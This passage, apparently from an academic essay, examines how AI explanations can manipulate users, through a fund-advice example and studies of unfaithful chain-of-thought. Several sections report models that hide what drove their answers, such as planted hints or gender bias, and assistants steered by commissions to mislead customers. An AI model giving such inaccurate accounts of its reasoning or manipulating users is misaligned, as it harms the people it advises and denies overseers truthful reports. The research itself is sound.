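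The view may also count too many systems as manipulative. In an early version, Klenk argued that newsfeed algorithms manipulate people because the algorithms do not intend their means of influence to reveal users' reasons. If AI systems have no intentions, as premise 2 says, then by this argument every AI system that influences people for some end manipulates them. Klenk recognises the danger that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which would erase the line between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. Talking about functions instead of intentions helps somewhat. If a provider tests several versions of the assistant and keeps the one whose explanations best help people compare funds, then revealing reasons is part of why the assistant gives Ana the explanation it does.

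### The explanation that came with the software

A developer who has to add explanations to a bank's loan rejections uses SHAP because her team's software library already includes it. Klenk lists such convenience among the motives that can make transparency manipulative, which sounds like a harsh judgment of someone who chose the easy option.

The developer might not count as manipulative, because the indifference view covers only influence that aims at an effect. If she only wanted to finish the task and didn't care how applicants reacted, she may not have been trying to influence anyone. But the bank presumably wants the explanations to have some effect, such as reducing complaints. Klenk doesn't settle whose motives count in an organisation, and the developer, her manager and the person who wrote the library code may all have had different ones.

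He tentatively suggests that when motives are mixed, the aim of revealing reasons need not be the only or main one, but it must be a real cause of the choice, so that it would still guide the choice if circumstances changed. We can ask what the developer would have done if tests had shown that SHAP confused applicants. If she would have replaced it, she cared about informing them and used convenience only to choose between acceptable options, but if she would have released it anyway, she was indifferent to whether it informed them.

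The indifference view is right that a provider is at fault if it never checks whether an explanation helps the people who receive it, but "negligence" seems a better word for this than "manipulation". A provider that doesn't check deserves a different response from one that keeps an explanation because it misleads people, and calling both manipulative hides that difference.

### The dispute over the FICO score

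Klenk used the indifference view to rescue an argument about credit scores. More than 90% of US lenders use the FICO algorithm to judge whether someone is creditworthy. The public can find out what kinds of data it uses, how the data are collected, and which data points count towards the score.

In 2022 Wang argued that this openness can itself be manipulative. As Klenk reconstructs the argument, borrowers learn that paying bills on time raises their score, so they start doing it. Gradually they see this rule as natural and necessary, which Wang calls the objectification of norms. They regard the score as scientific and neutral, and stop asking whether it is arbitrary, discriminatory or unfair. Lenders benefit because they can charge these disciplined borrowers higher interest with less risk of default. Wang concluded that the operators of such algorithms exploit people's weaknesses for their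 own ends, which he considered manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it.

Wang's worry goes further than the familiar one about selective disclosure. Gabriel and colleagues, who cite Wang, describe a fitness assistant that claims to optimise for the user's health but also optimises for engagement. They say transparency supports rational persuasion only to the extent that it is full and non-selective. That standard is hard to meet when a model has hundreds of features, and if Wang is right, even meeting it would not be enough.

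Franke, also in 2022, questioned whether transparency objectifies norms in this way and how much it would matter if it did. Following the norms may be in borrowers' own interest. Franke countered Socrates's view that the unexamined life is not worth living with Alfred North Whitehead's praise for being able to do more things without thinking about them. Someone who pays every bill on time out of habit has more attention left for other things.

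Wang replied in 2023 that companies can also manipulate people directly by changing their options, and that society has a duty to build algorithms that protect people's capacity to deliberate. Klenk agrees with the first point but notes that it doesn't show that transparency manipulates anyone.

Klenk's own objections concern the step from objectified norms to manipulation. Treating norms as objective is a general human tendency and often a useful one, so it is unclear why it should count as a weakness when sociability doesn't. Following rules unthinkingly also has drawbacks between equals, which leaves Wang's emphasis on unequal power unexplained. Klenk also argues that if the score is unfair, the fault lies in the score, and telling people how it works doesn't make them worse off, although they may miss a chance to get rid of it. Even Susser and colleagues don't count exploiting a weakness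 as manipulation unless the influence is hidden. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits her weakness without hiding anything.

Whether the disclosure harmed borrowers depends on what we compare their situation with. Klenk compares it with the status quo. Richens and colleagues, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, say that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. By that standard, the disclosure harmed borrowers if they would have overturned an unfair score had it not reassured them. Klenk also replies that there is no evidence that secrecy would have led to any such improvement, which seems a stronger argument.

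Klenk still agrees with Wang that transparency can be manipulative, but he repairs the argument by looking at why the operator chose its way of informing people. The operator contributed to people's thinking if it wanted to help them understand how the system decides or how to get a good score, but it manipulated them if it merely wanted them to approve of the score. Objectified norms may be one result of that manipulation. This account makes the operator responsible, whatever happens in borrowers' minds. But Klenk presents no evidence of the operator's aim, so the conclusion about FICO is only conditional.

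### Incentives created by training

A company's motives may be hard to discover, but researchers can sometimes study what its training process rewards. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. To find such incentives, they recommend causal influence diagrams, which show how a system's decisions affect the world and, through it, the reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path from its actions to its reward runs through that thing. For Ana's assistant, one path is:

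$$\text{explanation} \rightarrow \text{Ana's beliefs about fees} \rightarrow \text{purchase} \rightarrow \text{commission}$$

The assistant therefore has an incentive to influence what Ana believes about fees. But it would also have that incentive if the provider rewarded it for her balance after five years, because its explanation would still affect the balance through her beliefs. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe. So we also need to know which beliefs increase the reward. A commission favours explanations that lead Ana to overlook fund A's fees, whereas a reward based on her balance favours explanations that lead her to compare fees.

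An incentive to manipulate is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and a language model can pick up manipulative phrases from novels without being rewarded for manipulating anybody. Even a system with random settings could behave manipulatively, though this is extremely unlikely. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn. Designers can change these incentives, for example by penalising influence on users or by training the system on a deliberately false causal model in which its outputs have no effect on some aspect of the user.

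Their other two axes are covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Asking her whether she is aware is unreliable, because she may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt her to say yes. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, because someone who knows about an influence is either persuaded, if she assents to it, or coerced, if she doesn't. On that reasoning, an open guilt trip would not count as manipulation.

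To judge whether a system has harmed someone, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This is easy in Ana's case, because her goal clearly favours fund B, but much harder when a news service changes someone's politics, because people's politics change anyway and we don't agree on which changes are bad.

The main objection to this framework is that it doesn't specify how much of each ingredient makes an influence manipulative. This is partly by design, since Carroll and colleagues present it as a map of possible definitions. Responsibility is clearer, because designers choose the training setup. But outsiders can rarely inspect that setup, and companies have little reason to let them, since proof of manipulation would damage their reputation.

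### Behaviour that exists because it works

Pepp and her co-authors also drop the requirement of intention, but they see a risk that too much will then count as manipulation. In one example, Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a partner with whom he drank heavily. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex, and he is overwhelmed by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but obviously hasn't manipulated him.

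Their solution is to ask why the influential behaviour exists. The behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and exists partly because of that tendency. The Instagram algorithm shows extreme videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally choose to. The stranger's looks affect Daniel, but that effect is not part of why the stranger has them.

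This view seems to handle explanations better than the indifference view does. The assistant manipulates Ana if it omits fund A's fees because omitting them increased sales in training, but not if it omits them because someone left a database field empty. The developer who used SHAP for convenience isn't manipulating anyone either, because no tendency to bypass applicants' reasoning influenced the choice of explanation.

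The idea of bypassing rational decision-making is the weak point, because it fits badly with lies such as the table of swapped fees. To include them, Pepp and her co-authors would have to count supplying false premises as a way of subverting someone's reasoning. We would also need the assistant's training history to know whether it swaps the fees because doing so increased sales.

Pepp and her co-authors hold that the algorithm itself is the manipulator. They still place a duty on companies to take precautions before releasing such systems, even if the engineers have good intentions.

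### What users would choose with full information

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) judges statements by their effects. A statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to move people away from the beliefs they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices. Conditions are semi-ideal when people have all the available information relevant to the question and enough time to think about it. Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people, so he may accept that his test makes no allowance for honest mistakes.

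Ana would presumably choose fund B if she had the fees in front of her and a few quiet days to decide. Telling her "Fund A earns 5% a year" without mentioning fees tends to move her away from that choice, so it is manipulative, whatever anyone at the company intended. The lie that fund A is about to close counts as deceptive, but if it gets her to buy fund B, the test doesn't classify it as manipulative, because it moves her towards the choice she would endorse.

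Nobody can observe what Ana would think under semi-ideal conditions. Researchers could estimate it by comparing customers who receive the assistant's explanation with customers who receive complete information and a week to decide. They would still have to judge what information was relevant, and a provider would have an interest in keeping the list of relevant information short.

Berger objects that definitions like Tarsney's are too broad. They don't match what people usually mean by strategic deception, they include simple and fairly harmless cases, and they give researchers little guidance on what to look for inside a model. For example, an outdated fee in a table can mislead Ana just as a trained strategy of hiding fees can.

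This objection is serious for people looking for systems that scheme. It matters less to someone checking the explanations that users receive, because either failure can cost Ana the same 592 euros, and the provider is responsible for the text even if nobody proves intent. But the remedies differ, because the provider can correct an outdated fee in a minute, while an assistant whose reward comes from commissions may find another way to sell fund A after someone corrects the table.

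## Three ways an explanation can manipulate: wrong content, a different goal, or both

Someone reviewing the assistant's advice to Ana can read the explanation and compare the recommendation with her stated goal, even if they never learn what the provider intended or how training shaped the assistant. Carli and colleagues based their 2022 definition of manipulation on the explanation's content and the recommendation's fit with the user's goal.

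They had persuasive technology in mind, and they thought that researchers had largely overlooked the danger that such a system manipulates users through its explanations as well as its recommendations. They count as manipulation any situation in which:

1. the explanations for a recommendation are incorrect or biased, while the recommendation is meant to achieve the agreed goal
2. the explanations are correct, but the goal diverges from the one agreed earlier
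3. both the explanations and the overall goal have incorrect or biased elements.

A goal can't be incorrect in the way a statement can, so the last item presumably means that the explanation is faulty and the goal has also diverged. This working definition doesn't require that the provider meant to manipulate anyone or that the user failed to notice. According to the paper's conclusion, the field still lacks a clear definition.

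### Four versions of the advice to Ana

An explanation can be sound, meaning neither incorrect nor biased, or unsound, and the recommendation can serve the agreed goal or a different one. Three of the four combinations are ways an explanation can manipulate, and in the fourth nothing is wrong. Ana's two funds give an example of each combination. Both earned 5% a year before fees, but fund A charges 1.2% and fund B charges 0.2%.

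| | Recommendation serves the agreed goal | Recommendation serves the provider's commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound explanation** | "Buy B, because it charges 0.2% a year and A charges 1.2%." True; not manipulation | "Buy A, because it earned 5% a year before fees." True; manipulation |
| **Incorrect or biased explanation** | "Buy B, because it earned more than A before fees." False; manipulation | "Buy A, because its fee is lower than B's." False; manipulation |

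The false claim about fund B's returns leaves Ana with a false belief that can cost her money later, even though she ends up with the right fund. If the assistant told her that B earned 6% before fees, and B then raised its fee to 1.5%, she would expect B to grow by 4.5% a year and would keep it. It would really grow by 3.5%, less than the 3.8% she would get from A.

With the true claim about A's 5%, Ana loses about 592 euros over five years, although everything she hears is true. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case, imagining a shop owner who pays for a route-planning system to send drivers past the shop, whether or not that suits them. Fifty participants saw maps that gave the travel time of each route and chose one. An artificial adviser then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and they chose again. One adviser gave a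 truthful but very long explanation, padded with useless general remarks about topography and traffic signals. Another compared its route only with slower ones. These two advisers changed participants' choices over 43% of the time.

The long-winded adviser gave a true explanation to serve someone else's goal, and the one with the selective comparison added bias. An adviser that ranked the routes by speed in a table, with no explicit explanation, changed choices only 10.7% of the time. The gap suggests that much of the persuasion came from the explanations, though the table also made the faster routes easier to spot. Participants didn't have to drive the routes, so people who need to arrive on time might be harder to persuade.

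*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) also lists aims other than money that can displace the user's, such as avoiding liability and putting the provider's own beliefs into practice. If fund B held tobacco shares, a provider that disapproved of smoking could steer Ana to A with the same true sentence about its 5%, and the provider's goal would differ from Ana's just as much.

### What "correct" means

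The statement "Fund A earned 5% a year before fees" is true, but it is not a correct account of why the assistant recommended A. Carli and colleagues recognize this difference, warning that a plausible explanation may not faithfully reflect how a system reached its output. They also care about completeness, since they object to explanations that justify a recommendation by only one of its several outcomes. But their definition uses only the word "correct" and doesn't specify whether it covers truth, faithfulness, completeness or some combination.

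What counts as "correct" matters most when the goal has diverged. If "correct" includes faithfulness, the assistant must tell Ana that it recommends A because A pays a commission. If it also includes completeness, the assistant must give her both fees. Ana then knows that the assistant has a conflict of interest. Taken literally, the definition would still classify this as manipulation because the goal diverges, even though the explanation is correct. Yet most people would say that an adviser who discloses her commission has given the client a fair chance to walk away, even if clients don't always use that chance well.

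Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, in *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2022), drew a similar four-way grid with different criteria. They classify the reported decision by whether a model trained only for accuracy would have made it, and the explanation by whether it matches what a trusted method such as SHAP would show about the model that actually decided. Leaving out a factor that drove the decision makes an explanation untruthful. For the assistant that recommends A for the commission and mentions only the 5%, both the decision and the explanation would therefore be untruthful, whereas the table above counts the same advice as correctly explained.

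It seems better to read "correct" as "factually true", because this keeps the case of a true explanation with a hidden purpose, which is the most useful part of the definition. But fewer examples fit that case than it first appears. The sentence about A's 5% omits both fees, and if the omission counts as bias, the example belongs one row lower in the table. The case would be clearer if the assistant gave Ana every fee and return and still recommended A, hoping she wouldn't do the sum.

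The recommendation itself also implies something false. Ana asked for as much money as possible after five years, so "I recommend A" implies that A will give her that. Masters and colleagues treat the implied claim that the recommended route is better as a falsehood, even though one adviser's explanation was entirely truthful. To keep "correct" usable, we have to apply it only to the reasons the system states, not to what the recommendation implies.

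Later papers with some of the same authors separate the two senses of the word. *The Wildcard XAI* (Carli and Calvaresi, 2024) contrasts explanations of how a system reached its output with the "persuasive justifications" that language models produce, which argue that the output is reasonable and adapt to what the user already believes. *Beyond Technical Transparency* (Petrocchi, Tiribelli, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should give both justificatory and causal explanations, along with information about how they interpreted the question and warnings about uncertainty. For Ana, the justification would be fund A's return, and the causal explanation would be its commission. We can then require the justification to be true and the causal explanation to be faithful, without needing one word for both. Petrocchi and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that the system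 exerting the influence also writes the explanations of it.

### Honest mistakes

The definition seems too wide because it includes honest mistakes. Suppose the assistant recommends fund B and gives its fee as 0.3% because someone mistyped the figure. The explanation is incorrect, so by this definition the assistant has manipulated Ana, even though it is pursuing the agreed goal. Hardly anyone would call a typing error manipulation, especially when it makes the recommended fund look worse.

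Carli and colleagues might accept this result. They write that explanations can distort a user's freedom of choice "not necessarily in bad faith", but because of how developers programmed the device, how the interaction unfolded, or the user's own biases. They wanted criteria for assessing systems in advance and afterwards, and for that purpose a false fee needs correcting whoever caused it, but a label that applies to every error doesn't distinguish the worst ones.

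A better reply adds a condition from Klenk's indifference view, which Petrocchi and colleagues adopt. On this view, accidental influence isn't manipulation. That alone doesn't excuse the mistyped fee, because the assistant was trying to get Ana to buy B and used the fee to persuade her. But the view also doesn't count people as manipulating when they are trying to reveal reasons, and whoever entered B's fee meant to show Ana a relevant reason.

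Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, describes a grey area between accidental and intentional deception, in which people know the limitations of an explanation method and wilfully ignore or exploit them. A wrong fee can fall into a similar grey area. Suppose the assistant understates fund A's fee by mistake, and the provider finds out in March, notices that sales have risen, and leaves the figure alone until December. Once the provider knows, it is no longer an honest mistake, although customers saw the same wrong number in February and in November. Tekkesinoglu warns that auditors and regulators find it difficult to tell strategic misuse from a good-faith choice of method. To do so here, they would need something like the provider's internal messages or the date of the first complaint.

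### Fear and pressure in the service of the agreed goal

The definition also seems too narrow. Suppose the assistant recommends B and gives Ana the correct fees, but also sends her photographs of pensioners in unheated flats every morning until she buys. Everything it tells her is true and B serves her goal, so the definition treats this campaign like the plain fee comparison. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that emotional framing can sway judgment independently of an argument's merits, and the photographs have nothing to do with which fund is cheaper. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many accounts of manipulation locate some of the harm in the process itself, so Ana's gain doesn't show that the campaign was harmless.

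The definition could still cover this explanation if the photographs make it "biased", but "biased" would then mean anything wrong with an explanation other than falsehood.

Later in the same paper, Carli and colleagues offer a better answer, which is to judge the techniques instead of the effects. If manipulation need not be covert, as more and more people think, it becomes harder to tell whether someone was manipulated or made a deliberate choice. They therefore call a practice manipulative if it is meant to exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific, targeted person or group, and they call the result "almost superfluous". People who try to manipulate a user are equally responsible whether she recognises the technique and decides for herself or fails to recognise it and happens not to go along with it.

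This covers the photographs if the provider picked them because Ana had mentioned her fear of a poor old age. It also allows a regulator to act before anybody buys anything. In the route experiment, one of the advisers that Masters and colleagues built flattered participants about their "discerning taste" and changed their choices only 18% of the time. If the flattery was aimed at a weakness, judging the technique makes it objectionable in every trial, including the majority that we would call harmless if we counted only effects.

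Carli and colleagues recommend that explanations show how the suggested option would serve the user's goal rather than urge her to act. "B charges one percentage point less a year" meets that standard, unlike "Don't end up like these people."

The technique test works better as an addition to the three cases than as a replacement. An assistant that shows every customer the same false return for fund B gives an incorrect explanation without targeting anyone's particular weakness. The test also raises the questions about intention that the three cases avoided, because someone has to choose the target. It may also define targets too narrowly. Carli and Calvaresi later argue that all people tend to treat software as a person and that developers deliberately design for this tendency. A chatbot with a caring persona can exploit it without singling anyone out.

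In their 2022 paper, Carli and colleagues accept that manipulation can happen in the open, but their conclusion describes manipulated users as unaware of the ultimate reason for what they do. Both can be true if Ana sees the photographs for what they are but doesn't realise that they are why she bought. Their proposal to compensate victims whatever the consequences is harder to defend. If Ana ignores the photographs, the provider should still stop sending them, but it is unclear what it would owe her, except perhaps something for the distress.

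### When nobody has agreed on a goal

All three cases depend on an agreed goal. The goal is easy to identify in a weight-loss app or an investment service that asks for one at the start. But people also ask general-purpose chatbots questions such as "What should I do with my savings?" without having settled on a goal, and they change their minds as they talk. Suppose Ana says halfway through that she may need the money next year. If the assistant then recommends a savings account, it departs from the goal she agreed to earlier, so this sensible response counts as manipulative if the definition is taken literally.

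Carli and Calvaresi loosen the requirement, writing that AI systems should steer people only towards interests "expressed by the user or intended by the application". Going by the interests a user has expressed makes sense, because she can express them without a formal agreement and revise them later. But including what the application intends makes the requirement too weak. If a bank intends its application to sell fund A, selling A to Ana serves an intended interest and so meets the requirement.

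The best reply is probably to go by the latest goal the user has expressed, ask her when it is unclear, and check who caused any change in it. This fits another proposal in the 2022 paper, that an explanation should respond to the user's doubts and counter-arguments as they arise rather than to a profile of her personality.

However, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) warn in *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI* that interactive explanations may be even more persuasive, because the user's involvement and the system's human-like manner make it seem trustworthy, whether or not the explanations are adequate. An assistant that earns a commission could therefore try to change Ana's goal first. It might tell her that people sleep better when an experienced manager looks after their money. Once she says that she would like that too, it recommends fund A, whose manager has been in the job for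 thirty years. Fund A now serves a goal that Ana has accepted, and the explanation is true. To catch this, a reviewer has to treat the new goal as a recommendation too, and check that the assistant gave Ana sound reasons for adopting it and that those reasons relate to what she wanted when she arrived.

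## When an explanation is incorrect

The first of Carli and colleagues' three cases includes recommendations that serve the agreed goal but are explained incorrectly. An explanation can be wrong about the world (factually incorrect) or wrong about what produced the recommendation (unfaithful). *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) applies both standards to explanations of film recommendations. The paper defines a misleading explanation as one that fails either standard and also persuades the user.

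Maes and colleagues give two examples involving the film *The Bourne Identity*. In the first, a service finds the film by collaborative filtering but tells the user that it recommends the film because it is a spy film, like the James Bond films she enjoys. The explanation is true of the film but unfaithful, because the service did not compare the films' contents. In the second, a service that compares films by their contents recommends it to a fan of *Casino Royale* because "it is also in Paris", which Maes and colleagues class as a factual error.

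A false explanation can be faithful only if the system acted on the falsehood. The Paris example doesn't quite show this, because Maes and colleagues also write that the service misidentified what drove its recommendation, which would make the explanation unfaithful too. Suppose instead that a data feed lists fund A's fee as 0.12% when it is 1.2%. The assistant recommends A to Ana because it appears to be the cheaper fund, and gives her that reason. The explanation describes the assistant's reasoning accurately but gets the fee wrong, and Ana can find the error by checking the fund's own documents.

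Whether an unfaithful explanation also contains a falsehood depends on its wording. "Fund A earned 5% a year before fees" makes no claim about the assistant. "I recommend fund A because it earned 5% a year before fees" gives the assistant's reason for the recommendation, and is false if the real reason was the commission. Many customers will take the two sentences to mean the same thing, so a reviewer should consider what a typical customer would conclude as well as the literal meaning.

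### Plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, which they judge by what they already know about the subject. Language models often write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the final answer, and these chains usually read well. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the written steps differ from what the model did.

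Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method does give 95, but the explanation leaves out the lookup table. In another case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8. The derivation looked like a worked solution, but it was mathematically wrong and misrepresented how the model had reached its answer.

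A faithful explanation can also be implausible. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied on the word "Posting", even though that seems absurd.

A customer's approval is poor evidence that an explanation is correct. Maes and colleagues cite work by Sadeghi and colleagues suggesting that persuasive explanations can make users more confident in wrong predictions. Researchers also trust well-written reasoning too much. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, a method or safety argument relied on the chain as a true account of the model's computation.

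### Surrogates that agree with the system most of the time

When a simple surrogate model $g$ stands in for a complicated system $f$, we can count how often the two agree. This share is the surrogate's fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of cases where } g(x) = f(x)}{\text{number of cases}}$$

Suppose a bank explains its loan decisions with a surrogate model and tests it on 100 applicants. The surrogate agrees with the real system on 95 of them, so its fidelity is 95%. But 10 of the applicants live in one district, and all 5 disagreements are among those 10. Fidelity is 100% for the other 90 applicants and 50% for that district, the rate we would expect from a coin toss. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is bad enough that the bank should test the surrogate on more applicants from the district before sending anyone there an explanation.

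If the bank rejects an applicant from the district whom the surrogate would have approved, the surrogate can't explain her rejection. If the software still gives the surrogate's least favourable feature, say her income, as the reason, she may spend a year trying to earn more when her income had nothing to do with the decision.

High fidelity can also be uninformative. If the bank approves 95 of 100 applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time and explains nothing. Fidelity compares only outputs, so two models can agree for different reasons. If the bank's system rejects people by postcode, the surrogate rejects them by income, and the low-income applicants in the test data are exactly those from the rejected postcodes, fidelity is 100% but every explanation gives the wrong reason. The bank could discover this by changing only an applicant's postcode and checking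 whether the system's decision changes.

### Changing one concept at a time

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use the same idea to test what language models claim about themselves. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

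To turn this into a measurement, Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each concept in a question. The causal effect is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If changing the concept from $c$ to $c'$ turns the question $x$ into $x'$, the effect is

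$$D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x') \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over all the values $c'$ that the concept could have taken, where $Y$ is the model's answer. For the nurses, the raw percentages give

$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

The other number, the explanation-implied effect, is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. For gender it was 0. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across all the concepts in the question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that mattered most, and negative if they mostly mention concepts that made little difference.

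In the full experiments, a second language model identifies the concepts, writes the edited questions and judges what each explanation implies. The model under test answers each question 50 times. Matton and colleagues then pool information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order may not mean anything. One question described two men helping at a bake sale, a low-income man asking for help with measurements and a rich man checking the oven, and asked who was generally incompetent. All three models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about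 wealth, however, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The question was at least as ambiguous as before, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the refusals. The researchers suspect this is an effect of safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers.

On the same question, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one, but its explanations never mentioned the men's relative incomes. This hidden bias runs against the usual stereotype, though other biases in the data followed stereotypes. GPT-3.5's explanations left out social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher average faithfulness score. An employer choosing between the two models would need to know what the explanations leave out as well as how faithful they are on average.

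Scores were lower on 30 medical exam questions, ranging from 0.30 to 0.50. In a case about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival affected the answer more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

The samples are small, newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the second language model sometimes made mistakes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also object that changing one concept at a time misses how factors interact. When they applied the method to breast cancer cases, it produced patients whose details were medically inconsistent. This objection doesn't apply to the nurse example, because either applicant could easily have been a man or a woman.

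### Hints that models use but don't mention

In another kind of experiment, researchers plant the cause of a model's answer themselves. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) did this with multiple-choice exam questions and six kinds of hint. Some hints appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, some put an answer in the question's metadata, and some offered information from an unethical source. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that admitted it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In a further test, training a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards results, led it to exploit hints more, but it mentioned them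 less than 2% of the time.

Results from 2026 suggest that the problem is real but the original rates don't generalise. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints, and the hints always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and its chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong link to size. Rates also varied a lot by kind of hint. Models acknowledged information from unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

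Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between studies.

The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the method of judging. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search classified 74.4% as faithful, the search combined with a panel of language models classified 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7%. The methods disagreed most about hints that quoted an expert. A chain of thought that mentions a professor's opinion and then argues for the answer on other grounds contains the right keywords, but a stricter judge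 will check whether the answer depended on that opinion. One model ranked first out of 12 by one method and seventh by another. A rate from a single study is therefore weak evidence about how honest a particular model is.

The models mentioned the hint less often in their final answers, which are all that many users see. Young's keyword search found it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so some may have replied too briefly to discuss reasons. In either case, a provider that shows customers only the final answer can't defend its explanations by citing the candour of reasoning that customers never see.

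Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, challenge the hint test. They argue that turning a model's computation into a few sentences always loses something, so a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they replaced chains that failed the test with three dots, over 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the chains had contributed to those answers. They also sampled several chains per question. When the hint came from a professor, one model had a probability of almost 0.9 of mentioning it in at least one of 16 chains. Sampling more chains made little difference for hints in metadata.

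This defence helps researchers who want to know how a model works more than it helps users. If a model mentioned the hint in just 13% of its explanations, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention about 90% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.134)^{16} \approx 0.90$$

If the commission determined the recommendation and the one explanation Ana reads omits it, she has missed what she most needed to know, whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that the distinction matters for the remedy, since a developer might fix an incomplete explanation by asking for more detail.

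Models also give unfaithful explanations on standard questions, without any hints planted by researchers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and produced a different argument each time. Models with reasoning training did better but were still not entirely faithful.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

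The best recent evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other language models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, a score of 30%.

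Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

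These results can be reconciled with the hint experiments, because an explanation can mention most of what matters, and so help with prediction, while leaving out one factor the user would object to. For example, if Ana's assistant explained that it prefers funds with experienced managers and good past returns, predictors could guess its choices well, provided that such funds usually pay commission.

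### From error to manipulation

Maes and colleagues' word "misleading" fits any incorrect explanation that persuades people, no matter who is at fault. Manipulation is a more serious charge, and whether it applies depends mainly on why the explanation is incorrect and whether the provider would leave it uncorrected.

An honest error is one that nobody wanted and that the provider would correct on discovering it. Outsiders can't see what a provider wanted, but they can see which way its errors lean. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 wrong fees in the assistant's explanations, and 18 of them make the funds that pay commission look better. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 18 or more favouring those funds would be

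$$\frac{190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0002$$

or about 1 in 5,000. There might still be an innocent cause, such as a single outdated feed that supplies the fees for all the funds that pay commission. But the provider could easily produce evidence of that, and it is reasonable to ask for it.

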